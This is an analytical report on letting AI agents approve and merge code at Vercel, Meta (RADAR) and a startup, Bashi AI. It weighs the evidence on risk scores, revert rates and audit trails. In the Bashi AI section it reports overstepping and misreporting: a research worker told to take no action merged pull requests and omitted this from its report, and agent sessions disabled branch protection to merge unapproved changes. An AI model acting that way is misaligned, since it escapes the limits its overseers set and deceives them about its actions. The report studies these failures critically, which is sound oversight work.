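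Reviewers formally requested changes on 0.9% of low-risk pull requests. If that is a share of the 513 that were reviewed, the same rate would mean about 6 requests for changes among the 671 that were not. If it is a share of all 1,184, the number is about 14. Nobody reverted any of the 671, so the missed objections were perhaps minor, or their consequences have yet to appear. A team could reasonably decide that 6 to 14 objections don't justify 671 reviews, which is a good argument for the policy even if review does catch some problems.

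A required review also has effects that counting comments does not measure. Developers may take more care when they know a colleague will look at their code. A required review also prevents someone who steals one developer's account from merging code with that account alone, but under the new rule they can do so if the change gets a LOW label.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of another company, found silent approvals on about half of pull requests. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the revert rate stayed stable. These findings make Vercel's result less surprising, but reverts would not show a slow loss of quality at either company.

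### The compliance argument

Kacee Taylor, one of the post's three authors, heads governance, risk and compliance at Vercel and helped design the system from the start. Phamous and colleagues argue that frameworks such as SOC 2 allow this design because the frameworks do not specifically require review by a colleague. They say Vercel remained compliant with SOC 2 throughout, but do not quote an auditor's opinion on the new process.

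They argue that the classifier improves the process because every pull request now gets a written assessment, reviewers concentrate on risky changes, and Vercel tracks reverts, rollbacks and the classifier's accuracy every week. The tracking is the most convincing improvement, because Vercel had no routine way to tell whether reviews were working when they were mandatory. The written assessments are more useful to an auditor than a simple approval, but the same model chooses the label and writes the explanation, and it can write a fluent explanation for a wrong label.

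SLSA's Level 4 would be harder to meet, because Vercel's agent does not count as a trusted person and does not fit well within the exception for trusted robots.

Rewind prepared a formal risk assessment before giving its reviewer authority. North reports that the assessment covers 13 ways the system could fail, including a model upgrade that makes its judgement worse without anyone noticing. At Vercel, too, a new version of Gemini might label more security changes LOW even if nobody there changed the rules, and Vercel would have to detect this from its weekly accuracy figures.

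### Vercel's interest and the evidence since April

Vercel sells AI code review, so readers who come to believe that an agent can replace a human reviewer are potential customers. It launched Vercel Agent, with code review as one of its two main functions, in October 2025, months before publishing the trial (Vercel, 2025). In June 2026, Middleton and Dale (2026) announced in *An expanded Vercel Agent* that Vercel would charge $0.25 per million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on top of the model provider's price, including for code review.

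This is a reason to read the conclusions with care, but Phamous and colleagues publish enough numbers for a reader to question them. The company is more cautious when it describes the agent it sells. In its announcement of the expanded product, Vercel promises that the agent "never changes production on its own" and argues that safety cannot depend on an agent being right every time, so it relies on limited permissions and quick rollback of bad deployments. The same reasoning could justify automatic approval of small changes in Vercel's own repository, as long as someone notices the fault and a rollback can repair the damage, which it cannot do once data has leaked.

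Vercel made the workflow permanent and planned to extend it to more repositories. It does not appear to have published newer revert figures. At 200 unreviewed merges a week, this repository would have had about 5,000 more by early October 2026. If developers had still not reverted any of them, the upper limit on the revert rate would be below 0.1%. In *Agent responsibly*, Vercel also said it planned to compare the defects it catches with those that reach production. Results broken down by label would be better evidence about missed errors than a longer run without reverts.

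Other companies have reported similar results. Rewind's system spent one week only observing and one week able to approve changes. North counted no reverts or incidents linked to its approvals and called the numbers "directional". About 40% of pull requests qualified for automatic approval, many of them one-line updates to internal packages that Rewind had already tested. At Intercom, which makes customer service software, AI approved 19.2% of all pull requests without a human reviewer, according to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*. North quotes revert rates for Intercom's backend code of 0.53% when AI wrote the change and 5.39% when a person did. Those figures compare authors rather than reviewers, and engineers may well have given the AI the easier tasks.

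## Meta's RADAR: risk scores that set the review threshold

Meta lets a merge agent handle far more changes than Vercel does. Vercel's classifier gives each change one of two labels, whereas Meta's system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), ranks changes by how likely they are to cause an outage. A cut-off in that ranking helps decide which changes can skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, a 2026 paper by Adams, Banga and other Meta employees, explains how RADAR works and reports results for 535,290 changes. Meta has not released the underlying data.

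### The growth in code

The average change that a person merged at Meta grew by 105.9% in one year, measured in significant lines of code. The number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of that rise to AI agents. If both figures hold for the same changes, reviewers face about 3.1 times as much code per developer as a year earlier (2.059 × 1.51). The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though Adams and colleagues don't say by how much. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

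### The steps before an automatic merge

RADAR first checks who or what wrote the change. Automated changes come from three kinds of source:

- *Deterministic codemods* apply one exactly specified edit throughout the code, such as replacing an outdated function with its successor.
- *AI codemods* also edit code in bulk, but a language model writes each change, so the results vary.
- *RACER runbooks* are stored prompts for Meta's coding agent, RACER. Each runbook covers one kind of task, such as removing unused code or repairing broken tests.

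A change from an AI codemod or a runbook then goes through these steps:

1. Its source must be one that Meta has vetted for automatic merging.
2. It must not touch open-source code, code that needs extra reviews, or code that falls under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a US law on companies' financial reporting.
3. Its Diff Risk Score, a prediction of how likely it is to cause an outage, must be low enough for that source.
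4. A language model must approve it.
5. RADAR waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject the change, and then merges it.

A change that fails any check goes to a human reviewer. The exclusions in step 2 apply regardless of the model's output, as does Vercel's code-owner rule.

The language model in step 4 reads the code and looks for predefined signs of safety and risk. Signs of safety include new tests, documentation, formatting and the removal of unused code. Signs of risk include bugs, security holes, slow code and large structural changes. To approve a change, the model must find no sign of risk, place every part of the change in a safe category and give a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10. Adams and colleagues do not report how often such approvals are wrong, so it is hard to know how reliable a score of 8 is. They also describe a looser rule that lets the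 model approve a change to the program's behavior if it rates the change correct and low-risk.

The delay in step 5 lets people reject a change but does not require anyone to look at it. RADAR has reviewed up to 25,000 changes in a day, so many of those it approves probably merge without anyone reading them. The number of changes rejected during the delay would show how much protection it adds, but Adams and colleagues report neither that number nor the length of the delay.

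Changes that people write follow a different route. The author must have a suitable role or a record of recent contributions, as well as an associated on-call rotation (engineers who take turns responding to outages). If the change passes the exclusions, the risk score and the language model's review, the author can merge it at once and a colleague reviews it afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria, and a change that meets them needs no human review.

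### What the Diff Risk Score predicts

Meta originally developed the score for code freezes, periods such as the Christmas shopping season when it used to stop most merges to avoid outages. The score let the company hold back only the riskiest changes. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus and Abreu, 2025) reports that Meta held back 16% of changes during the freeze of winter 2023. Compared with the previous year's freeze, it merged 42% more changes and had 52% fewer outages, though other differences between the two winters may have contributed. By August 2025, Meta had found 19 uses for its risk tools (Meta, 2025).

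Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) explain in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* how they built the version based on a language model. They trained the model on past changes, labelled 1 if they had caused a severe incident and 0 otherwise. The model takes a change's title, test plan and edited lines as input, and the risk score is the probability it assigns to a label of 1. Experts at Meta investigate every severe incident to find its cause, so these labels are probably more reliable than those in most research on software faults, where researchers have to guess from later repairs which change caused the fault.

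However, the training data came from a period when colleagues reviewed changes before they were merged. If a reviewer noticed a dangerous mistake and the author fixed it, the corrected change caused no incident and counted as safe. The score therefore estimates how risky a change is when people also review it, but RADAR uses the score to decide whether they need to. The model could give a low risk score to a type of change that is safe only because reviewers reliably catch its mistakes.

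The consequences of an error also differ. During a code freeze, a dangerous change with a low score had still been through ordinary review, whereas under RADAR it may reach users without anyone having read it.

Whoever writes a change can also influence its risk score. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes using LLM-Based Prediction Models* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) shows that Meta's review tool displays advice on risky changes, including to write a more comprehensive test plan. This may well lead a developer to test more, but an AI agent could write a longer plan without making the change any safer.

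### Percentile thresholds

Meta expresses the cut-offs as percentiles. Under a threshold of P20, only the 20% of changes with the lowest risk scores qualify. A higher number is therefore more permissive. The defaults are:

| Threshold | Changes that qualify | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| P5 | The safest 5% | Human authors |
| P20 | The safest 20% | Most AI sources, including runbooks that are not on the allowlist |
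| P50 | The safest 50% | Runbooks on the allowlist, which have strong safety records |

People face the strictest threshold. A runbook makes the same kind of edit again and again, so Meta can judge it by its record, whereas an engineer's next change could be almost anything. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the line between runbooks and engineers is blurred because people also use AI to write code. An engineer who submits such code as her own work would face P5, even if an allowlisted runbook could have produced the same edit under P50.

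A percentile measures risk only relative to other changes, so the amount of risk a threshold allows can change without anyone changing the setting. If AI tools made every change at Meta twice as likely to cause an outage, half of all changes would still fall under P50. Conversely, if bots submitted many trivial edits and Meta recalculated the ranking, those edits would rank as the safest and push other changes above the cut-off.

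### How a runbook earns wider scope

RADAR evaluates each runbook separately. Over the previous 60 days, the runbook must have caused no production incidents, had few reverts and few rejections by human reviewers, and merged a minimum number of changes. RADAR can therefore treat two runbooks differently even when they make identical edits, if one has a history of reverts.

Each runbook has a daily cap on automatic merges. The cap starts low and can rise to 2,000 for runbooks with good records. If a runbook with the highest cap develops a fault that takes a day to notice, it could merge about 2,000 faulty changes.

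A denylist permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive code. Without it, an incident would drop out of the record after 60 days. RADAR also excludes runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test", so that people keep control of changes to the test infrastructure. This filter is crude because a runbook can edit tests without having "test" in its name.

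A record of zero incidents, like Vercel's zero reverts, is weaker evidence than it sounds. Liu and colleagues estimate that about two in a thousand changes cause an outage. A runbook with that average risk would have an 82% chance of getting through 100 changes without an incident (0.998¹⁰⁰). The chance would fall to 5% after about 1,500 changes. RACER merged about 3,000 changes a week in total, or some 26,000 in 60 days, so at most 17 runbooks could have reached 1,500. Reverts are more common than incidents and give an earlier warning. Adams and colleagues do not publish the minimum number of changes.

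A runbook may have a clean record partly because reviewers corrected its work, and it will lose that help once it is promoted to automatic merging. Of the changes RACER merged, 59% needed no revision by a person, so people revised the other 41%. The rejection rate does not fully capture this help, since a reviewer can ask for a correction without rejecting the change. The rate becomes even less informative after promotion, because fewer people look at the changes.

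### Why some changes skip the model's review

Changes from vetted deterministic codemods skip both the risk score and the language model's review, on the grounds that Meta has already reviewed the transformation itself. If a codemod replaces one function name with another in 5,000 places, reading the same replacement 5,000 times adds little. AI codemods are not exempt, because their next change may differ from the ones people have seen.

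A deterministic codemod makes the same edit every time, but the code around the edit varies. It might correctly rename a function everywhere and still break a program that builds the function's name from pieces of text at runtime. Tests may catch this. Adams and colleagues list no daily cap for deterministic codemods and no requirement for a clean record, so their safety depends heavily on the initial review and the tests.

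### What remains after flagging the riskiest 10%

Adams and colleagues illustrate the score with a model that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that would cause an incident. Suppose developers submit 100,000 changes, of which 200 would cause an incident, in line with the rate of two in a thousand:

| | Changes | Incident-causing changes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 10% | 10,000 | 120 | 12 per 1,000 |
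| Remaining 90% | 90,000 | 80 | 0.9 per 1,000 |

A flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to be dangerous as one of the remaining 90%. But the remaining group is so large that it still contains 80 of the 200 dangerous changes. If the company stopped reviewing that group, it would rely on tests and other checks to catch those 80.

The 60% in this example is higher than the published measurements. Abreu and colleagues tested models on 181,052 changes in one part of Meta in 2023. The best model caught 42.3% of incident-causing changes when it flagged 10% of all changes, and 88.5% when it flagged half.

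### What the low incident rate shows

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR-reviewed changes had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents, but they do not publish the rates themselves. If two in a thousand of the other changes caused an incident, for example, the reviewed changes would have caused about 21 incidents, compared with more than 1,000 at the rate for other changes.

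These differences are too large to be chance, but selecting low-risk changes would produce a large difference even if human review had no effect. In Abreu and colleagues' data, the safest half of changes contained only 11.5% of the dangerous ones, so its incident rate was 7.7 times lower than the riskier half's. These changes, however, came from a period when peer review was standard. RADAR adds stricter thresholds for many sources, excludes sensitive code and rejects changes that the language model flags as risky. It also favours types of work that seldom cause outages, such as formatting and removing unused code. Selection alone could therefore explain a ratio of one fiftieth.

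Adams and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They call the comparison observational and warn that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. Their conclusion that automation can relieve reviewers "without compromising production safety" is stronger than the comparison supports.

The best evidence for the policy is in a footnote. Adams and colleagues write that experts examined every production incident and deemed none to have been "detected by a human reviewer". This probably means that a reviewer would not have caught any of the faults. If so, the experts considered the right question, which is what human review would have added. But they knew the outcomes when they judged the incidents, and Adams and colleagues do not report how many incidents there were or whether the experts were independent of the project. They also report no similar examination of the reverted changes.

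The rates are also hard to interpret because they are calculated over all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it did not merge. Only merged changes can cause incidents or be reverted. If all the incidents and reverts came from changes that RADAR merged, the rates per merged change would be 1.6 times as high. The incident rate would then be about 1/31 of the comparison rate instead of 1/50, and the revert rate would be slightly more than half of its comparison rate instead of one third. People may also have merged some of the changes that RADAR turned down, in which case the figures partly measure human review.

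A breakdown of changes by source would also help. RACER merged about 3,000 changes a week, far too few to account for most of the changes RADAR handled. If a large share of those came from deterministic codemods, which skip the risk score and the model's review, the results would provide little evidence of how well either works.

Total incidents can also rise even when the rate per change is low. Paul (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, a Reuters investigation based on internal documents, reports that AI agents were not delivering the productivity gains Meta had hoped for. Cornelißen (2026), in *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features*, lists the investigation's main figures. Changes to internal platforms and infrastructure rose by 220% in a year, while changes that gave users new or improved features rose by 36%. Major technical and security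 incidents rose by 40%, and the time staff spent fixing them rose by 70%. Veja's *Zuckerberg planejou substituir equipes da Meta por IA, mas projeto fracassou* reports that Meta did not comment on these figures.

Nothing in these accounts links the additional incidents to RADAR, and Adams and colleagues don't give the exact dates needed for a comparison. The figures show why a company should track total incidents as well as the rate per change. If the number of changes more than triples while incidents rise by 40%, each change is safer on average, but engineers still have 40% more incidents to deal with.

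### The move from P25 to P50

During the rollout, Meta relaxed a risk threshold from P25 to P50, which doubled the share of changes that could qualify on their risk score. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues write that relaxing the threshold increased the number of automatic approvals while safety remained stable, but they do not specify which sources it affected.

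The published figures cannot confirm either part of that claim. They include no approval rate from before the move, and the revert and incident ratios cover all 535,290 changes, combining results from before and after it. Adams and colleagues also note that Meta may have admitted new sources or altered its models and checks around the same time. An improvement in one of these could have hidden an increase in risk from the looser threshold.

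The 2023 test gives a rough idea of the risk of the newly admitted changes, those between P25 and P50. The safest half of changes contained 11.5% of the dangerous ones. If these were spread evenly within that half, the newly admitted changes would cause incidents at 23% of the average rate. If all of them lay above P25, the rate would be 46% of the average. If higher scores mean higher risk, the true rate lies between these two figures. The newly admitted changes were therefore probably safer than average, but they could have been much riskier than those that already qualified.

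Adams and colleagues also report that 26.31% of changes passed RADAR Verification, the stage that lets people merge a change before a colleague reviews it. That is more than the default threshold of P5 would suggest, since only about one change in 20 should score low enough to pass. Many organisations may have chosen looser thresholds, or the 26.31% may refer only to changes that had already passed the earlier checks.

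In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues describe a controlled test at Meta that randomly divided 15,794 of the riskiest changes into two groups. One group went through ordinary review, while in the other the tool assigned an additional reviewer and prompted authors for a reason if they tried to merge without resolving the warning. After five weeks, authors in the second group had abandoned 13% more changes, and 9.6% more of the changes had ended up below the high-risk threshold. The time from submission to merging rose by only 0.45%.

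That trial measured behaviour and risk scores, not incidents, so it does not prove that the additional reviewers prevented outages. But it shows that random assignment is practical, so Meta could have randomly kept half of the changes between P25 and P50 under human review and compared the two halves.

A comparison based on incidents would take a long time. If four changes in 100,000 caused an incident under human review, each group would need about 590,000 changes for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Even at RADAR's peak of 25,000 reviewed changes a day, that would take nearly seven weeks. Reverts and reviewers' objections would give results sooner, but they measure harm less directly.

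### A reduction of more than 100%

Adams and colleagues state that RADAR reduced the median time from submitting a change to closing it by "over 330%". A reduction in time can't exceed 100%, which would bring it to zero. They may have divided the difference by RADAR's time instead of the time for human-reviewed changes, in which case human-reviewed changes took 4.3 times as long and the reduction was about 77%. If they meant that human-reviewed changes took 3.3 times as long, the reduction was about 70%.

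The reported 35% fall in the median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review can be taken literally. But both figures compare RADAR's changes with human-reviewed ones, and simple changes tend to close faster whoever reviews them. Adams and colleagues describe their method as similar to difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over time to cancel out any constant difference between them. They do not publish the full model, and the results they present compare two groups of changes. RADAR very likely saves time, because a program can review a change without waiting for a person to be free, but the amount is uncertain.

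### An organisation that stopped using the score for bots

Organisations within Meta can set their own thresholds. Meta originally developed the risk score for one of them, called OrgA in the paper. OrgA relaxed its threshold for bots so far that the score no longer holds back their changes. Adams and colleagues describe this as "effectively bypassing DRS gating for bot diffs" and relying directly on the language model's review. They also report that OrgA applies P50 to allowlisted runbooks and P20 to other AI bots. The two descriptions may refer to different times or different groups of bots.

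This was a deliberate choice that Meta has documented, unlike the gradual erosion of a permission or a test. Adams and colleagues give the general reason that organisations differ in how much risk they accept. They also argue that a company can start with cautious thresholds and relax them as it gains experience.

Another of their arguments may explain why OrgA was willing to rely on the language model. They write that the model can approve changes that simpler checks would wrongly treat as risky, such as a large but trivial reorganisation of code. The risk score could also be too high for such changes. In Liu and colleagues' example, the review tool's reasons for a warning include a high line count and earlier incidents in the same folder. A bot change that removes unused code from 200 files may get a high score even though it doesn't alter the program's behaviour. If most of the bot changes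 that the score blocked in OrgA were like this, the score was wasting reviewers' time.

The risk score and the reviewing model rely on different information. The score comes from a model trained on past incidents at Meta, while the reviewing model compares the code with general categories of safe and risky edits. A one-line change that looks harmless may resemble one that caused an earlier outage. Without the score, the reviewing model has to detect that risk by itself.

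In the 2023 test, the safest half of the changes contained 11.5% of the dangerous ones. As a rough estimate, removing a P50 threshold would therefore expose the reviewing model to almost nine times as many dangerous changes. The total number of changes would only double, so the proportion of dangerous ones would rise about fourfold. The effect is probably smaller for bots, because their changes are mostly simpler than those in the test. The exclusions would also remain in place, as would the daily caps and the 60-day record for runbooks.

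Adams and colleagues describe the exclusions, the risk score and the language model's review as three layers that a change must pass. All three may still run in OrgA, but almost no change can fail the risk score there. An auditor could easily miss this, because finding it requires checking OrgA's threshold or counting the changes the score has rejected.

Adams and colleagues do not report OrgA's results separately, so it is unclear whether the choice was safe. Meta probably has the data to find out, because it calculates a risk score for every change, even when the score does not block the change. It could count how many of the bot changes merged in OrgA with scores above the usual threshold caused incidents or were reverted. The best comparison would be with similar bot changes with equally high scores that went to a human reviewer in another organisation. If reviewers there rejected or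 corrected many of them, OrgA's policy would look risky even if it had not yet caused an outage.

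## Bashi AI, 2026: agents approving through a person's account

Vercel and Meta openly let a program approve changes. At Bashi AI, a London startup, AI agents approved changes through the technical lead's GitHub account, and GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals by the lead. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines twelve weeks of this practice. Adam Manji is himself the technical lead, so he had unusually good access to what the agents did, but he also has a stake in the result.

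### Three people and one administrator account

Bashi AI builds software that reads borrowers' financial documents and drafts credit memos for funds that lend money. Prospective clients wanted to know how it protects those documents, so the company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit and had to be able to explain how every change reached the product.

The engineering team consisted of the lead and two software engineers, who reviewed pull requests and also wrote code with the help of agents. All the agents were sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent. The lead ran many sessions at once, in four roles:

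- The *orchestrator* kept track of active work, wrote instructions for other sessions, combined their results and ran the merges.
- The *project-management session* reviewed pull requests before the lead saw them, drafted messages and submitted approvals.
- *Lane sessions* each worked on one area, such as a single feature.
- *Workers* were helpers that another session started for one limited step.

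No agent had its own GitHub identity. The engineers' sessions used the engineers' logins, and the lead's sessions used the lead's login, which could open, review and merge pull requests and change the branch protection settings.

For the audit, Bashi AI chose a control that required a pull request for every change to main and every release to the production branch. Someone other than the author had to approve the pull request, and a required check named `test` had to pass. Anything pushed to the production branch went live automatically. GitHub's branch protection enforced these requirements on both branches and dismissed approvals when new commits arrived. The company deliberately exempted working branches, where agents assembled larger changes.

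Two scripts made this routine. The project-management session ran one that looked up the checks on a pull request's head commit and, if all had passed, submitted an approval through the lead's account. The script used only test results, although the session had usually reviewed the code with its own language model beforehand. The orchestrator ran the other script, which worked through a list of approved pull requests one at a time. It updated each branch from main, waited for `test` to pass on the new head commit, and merged.

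Bashi AI tightened enforcement of its approval rule in steps. Until 27 September 2026, administrators could merge without an approval, and usually did. From 28 September to 2 October, the team worked under the rule but suspended it for individual merges during a security repair. From 3 October, the team kept the rule in force.

### Matching GitHub's records to agent transcripts

The study covers all 786 pull requests that the team merged between 21 July, when the repository began, and 16 October. Manji combined GitHub's records of reviews, test runs and merges with about 2,240 saved files from agent sessions. He searched the files for approval and merge commands and matched each one to the GitHub event that followed, allowing ten minutes for a direct command and four hours for a script that waits for tests. A hand check of 30 random matches found one error, where a different agent command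 had performed the merge.

Claude Code deletes its transcripts after about 30 days, so the surviving ones start on 14 September. Because they come only from the lead's computer, nobody could check the actions of the engineers' agents in the same way.

Most of the agents' work could not have been identified without transcripts. Some coding agents add a line to a commit that names them as co-author, but at Bashi AI this depended on the session's setup. The lead's account opened 487 pull requests, and only 59 of them carried an agent marker. Transcripts were available for 342 of the unmarked ones and show that agent sessions opened 330 of those. Counting marked and unmarked cases together, Manji associates 657 of the 786 pull requests (84%) with agents.

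Agents also act through human accounts in other projects. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a mathematics project in which language-model sessions generated all 2,778 commits, but 1,990 were recorded under human accounts with no agent marker. *Agent or Human?* (2026) cites a check of 6,618 pull requests labelled as human-written in a public dataset, which found explicit signs of an agent in 5% of them. Projects that review changes from human accounts more leniently than changes from agents will therefore often apply the wrong threshold.

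### The gate test

Manji did not assume that branch protection had worked. He recomputed from GitHub's records whether each merge had met the rule, using a short procedure:

1. Take the pull request's head commit and the time of the merge.
2. Collect the approvals that accounts other than the author's submitted before the merge. Leave out any that GitHub dismissed or that the same reviewer later replaced with a different verdict.
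3. Check that at least one remaining approval names the head commit.
4. Collect every run of `test` on the head commit that started before the merge. If there is none, the merge fails the test.
5. Take the run that started last, and check that it succeeded and had finished before the merge.

A merge passes only if it meets the conditions in steps 3 and 5. Step 4 needs every run because GitHub's API returns only the latest one by default. If `test` failed, someone merged anyway, and a second run passed an hour later, the default response would show only the successful run.

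The procedure does not check two of Bashi AI's other settings, which require the branch to be up to date with main and reviewers' comments to be resolved. It also examines the head commit rather than the new commit GitHub creates on main, so it could miss two changes that pass separately but fail together. Checking all 786 pull requests takes only about a thousand read requests, few enough to run the procedure every week.

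Leaving out 63 pull requests from a dependency bot, the results were:

| Period and destination | Merges | Approval on head commit | Passing check on head commit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 27 September, all branches | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| 28 September to 2 October, all branches | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| From 3 October, all branches | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 |
| From 3 October, into main only | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |

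In the first period the tests nearly always passed, but the approval was missing. The perfect score for main in the last period reflects GitHub's controls more than the team's conduct, since a protected branch with enforcement switched on should refuse any merge that lacks passing tests or approval. The recomputation is most useful for finding merges that branch protection did not cover, and it found 24 of those after 27 September.

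### Seventy-one approvals and an unknown decider

Every one of the 263 merges into main from 3 October had a valid approval from an account other than the author's. The approvals came from these accounts:

| Account that opened the pull request | Account that approved it | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| The lead's | An engineer's | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's | 7 |
| An engineer's | The lead's, with an agent session submitting the approval | 71 |

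The 71 merges are 27% of the 263 total, but that share understates how common the practice was, because the lead's account could not approve the 185 pull requests it had opened itself. The engineers' accounts opened the other 78, and 71 of those (91%) entered main solely on an approval that an agent session had submitted. On 57 of the 71, the engineer's side also carried agent markers, so one agent had worked on the change and another had submitted the approval, while GitHub's record shows one person checking a colleague's work.

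The lead's account also made 317 of the 332 non-bot merges after 27 September, and Manji traced all but seven of them to a session or to a script that an agent had written.

These figures show who submitted the approvals but not who decided to give them. In some cases the lead decided and a session passed the decision on. In others the lead left the decision to a session instructed to look for faults. Nobody recorded which approvals were which, and the two kinds look identical on GitHub. Manji calls the 71 "approvals whose decider cannot be established".

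The study therefore does not show that 27% of changes reached main without a human decision; the true share could be much smaller. Treating the 71 as approvals by the technical lead would also be wrong, although they appear that way in the repository. An assessor applying SLSA's Level 4, which requires two trusted persons, would find two authorised people on each of them.

A fuller log from GitHub would not have settled the question. In the preprint *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) compared the documentation of four coding agents and of GitHub's controls with the terms of service that make users responsible for checking the output. They found that GitHub's audit log records that an account submitted a review, but not whether the review was an approval. They also point out that an approval never recorded what the reviewer had understood, even when every reviewer was a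 person. Agents also make it uncertain whether a person was involved at all.

### What the engineers' approvals rested on

The other 192 merges had an engineer's approval, but Manji does not present them as reviewed only by people. On 18 October he asked both engineers how they work. One, E1, uses review agents to read the change, run the tests and draft the review. E1 then checks the agents' findings, reads the text that will appear under E1's name and decides whether to post it. Asked to rate the statement that they had read and understood every changed line, E1 gave it 3 out of 5 and the other engineer, E2, gave it 4.

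An approval by E1 thus rests on a stated human decision, which the 71 lack. But a person who starts from an agent's findings may overlook whatever the agent overlooked. E1 tries to compensate by testing claims against real data. In one example E1 gave, a test in an agent-built change had passed on GitHub but failed in three out of five runs on E1's computer, and the team fixed it before merging. Both engineers said review was most useful when they compared the change with something outside the diff, and added little when they only reread the code or confirmed what the tests already showed.

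E1 also described approving two agent-built pull requests on 16 October on the condition that the team first correct a figure that could otherwise pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it counted both as ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged them without the correction. Manji concludes that conditions belong in a request for changes, which blocks the merge. This is sensible advice, but it may not prevent a merge when a login is shared. According to GitHub, anyone with write permission can dismiss a blocking review when the reviewer is unavailable, unless the repository restricts who may do so. A session using the lead's account would have had write permission.

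### Written instructions and a worker that merged anyway

The agents' task scope existed only in the instructions they received. On 19 August a session started a worker to do research and explicitly told it to report back and take no action. The worker merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. Its report did not mention the merges, and the team discovered them through a routine query.

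Since then Bashi AI has given sessions separate copies of the files, and branch protection now stops unapproved merges into main. Neither measure would stop a research worker from merging an already approved pull request, because the worker's login still allows it.

The team usually responded to a mistake of this kind by writing a new rule in a file that later sessions were supposed to read. It wrote 45 such corrections between 21 September and 8 October. By Manji's count, technical controls enforced 3 of them and partly enforced 7, while the other 35 were only instructions. A language model helped with this classification and no second person checked it, so the exact split is uncertain. The study does not report how many of the 35 the agents later broke.

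Evidence from other projects suggests that the answer would vary widely from rule to rule. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared 2,053 written instructions for coding agents with the commits the agents then made. The agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. These figures are rough, since half of the instructions applied to three commits or fewer, and about three in ten of the automated checks in a sample the researchers inspected were faulty. The study could also measure only instructions that leave a trace in the code, which excludes orders to take no action. Even so, a team that confirms its agents obey a few rules has learned little about whether they obey the rest. Voria and colleagues tentatively suggest enforcing workflow rules with tools such as branch protection instead of written instructions.

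OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports a comparable failure during an internal evaluation. A model told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, opened a pull request in a public GitHub repository.

### Agents that switched off their own controls

Every session that used the lead's login could change branch protection. At 12:59 UTC on 25 September, a session turned on the setting that extends the approval rule to administrators. Another session turned it off at 14:03. That session and its workers then merged nine pull requests as administrators, and they turned the setting back on at 16:19. None of the ten pull requests merged that day had an approval.

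The suspensions became shorter and more systematic. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the number ten seconds later. From 30 September, during the security repair, the team's merge script lifted the rule for administrators before each merge and restored it right after.

Eighteen merges between 28 September and 2 October failed the gate test because they had no prior approval. Sixteen went into main, one was a release to production and one went into a working branch. Fourteen received approval afterwards and four never did. The transcripts show a matching settings change for every unapproved merge into a protected branch, and an agent session issued every such change that Manji found.

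The suspensions from 30 September took place under an emergency change that the team had recorded, and a company may have good reason to fix a security problem before a colleague is free to approve the fix. Manji does not say who decided on the suspension of 25 September. The suspensions therefore do not show that the agents defied the rule. The weakness is that a session that could submit an approval could also remove the requirement for one, so nothing technical separated an authorised exception from an unauthorised one.

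Such a suspension is also hard to find later. GitHub's settings page shows only the current rules, so an auditor who looked before and after the ten-second gap on 29 September would have seen the same requirement both times. The company's GitHub plan did not include programmatic access to the audit log, so Manji had to reconstruct the history from the transcripts and the team's change log. Any change made through the website would be missing from the transcripts.

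### Four failed checks that the log called green

With enforcement off, the merge script was the only remaining check, and on 1 October it failed too. After someone re-ran a failed job, the script read the pull request's combined status, a summary of several results, instead of the result of `test` on the head commit. It treated the tests as passed and merged four pull requests. Three of them had a completed run of `test` that had failed, and the fourth had no run that started before the merge. The team's change log listed all four as passing.

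The practical damage was probably small. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on main that day, so the four changes may not have caused the failure. The false log entries matter more, because the log was one of only two sources for what happened while protection was off. Manji found that the entries were false by checking the individual test runs, as the gate test does.

The script now looks up the named check on the head commit and requires it to have passed. All 263 later merges into main had a passing check, but branch protection was enforcing the same condition by then, so they do not show how well the repaired script would work alone.

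The Homebrew bot had failed in a related way in 2021, when it relied on a library's summary of a change without checking the files. In both cases the rule was sound, but the program applied it to the wrong information.

### Seven merges in 58 seconds

By 14 October, agents had built a redesign of the product's interface as a stack of eight pull requests, each building on the branch of the one below. Only the lowest, number 1337, was to merge directly into main. Between 17:05 and 17:15 UTC an engineer's account approved the whole stack, with 459 to 870 characters of review text on each pull request. Ten minutes is a short time for so much text and code, though the engineer may have read the changes earlier, and review agents may have drafted the text.

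The orchestrator planned to fold the stack from the top down into number 1337 and then merge the result into main. At 17:16:43 it issued a single command that merged the upper seven in turn:

| Pull request | Approval covers merged revision | Merged at (UTC) | Start of `test` on that revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1345 | Yes | 17:16:47 | 55 min 26 s before the merge |
| 1344 | No | 17:16:56 | 10 min 33 s after the merge |
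| 1343 | No | 17:17:06 | 9 min 2 s after the merge |
| 1342 | No | 17:17:15 | 7 min 45 s after the merge |
| 1340 | No | 17:17:25 | 10 min 56 s after the merge |
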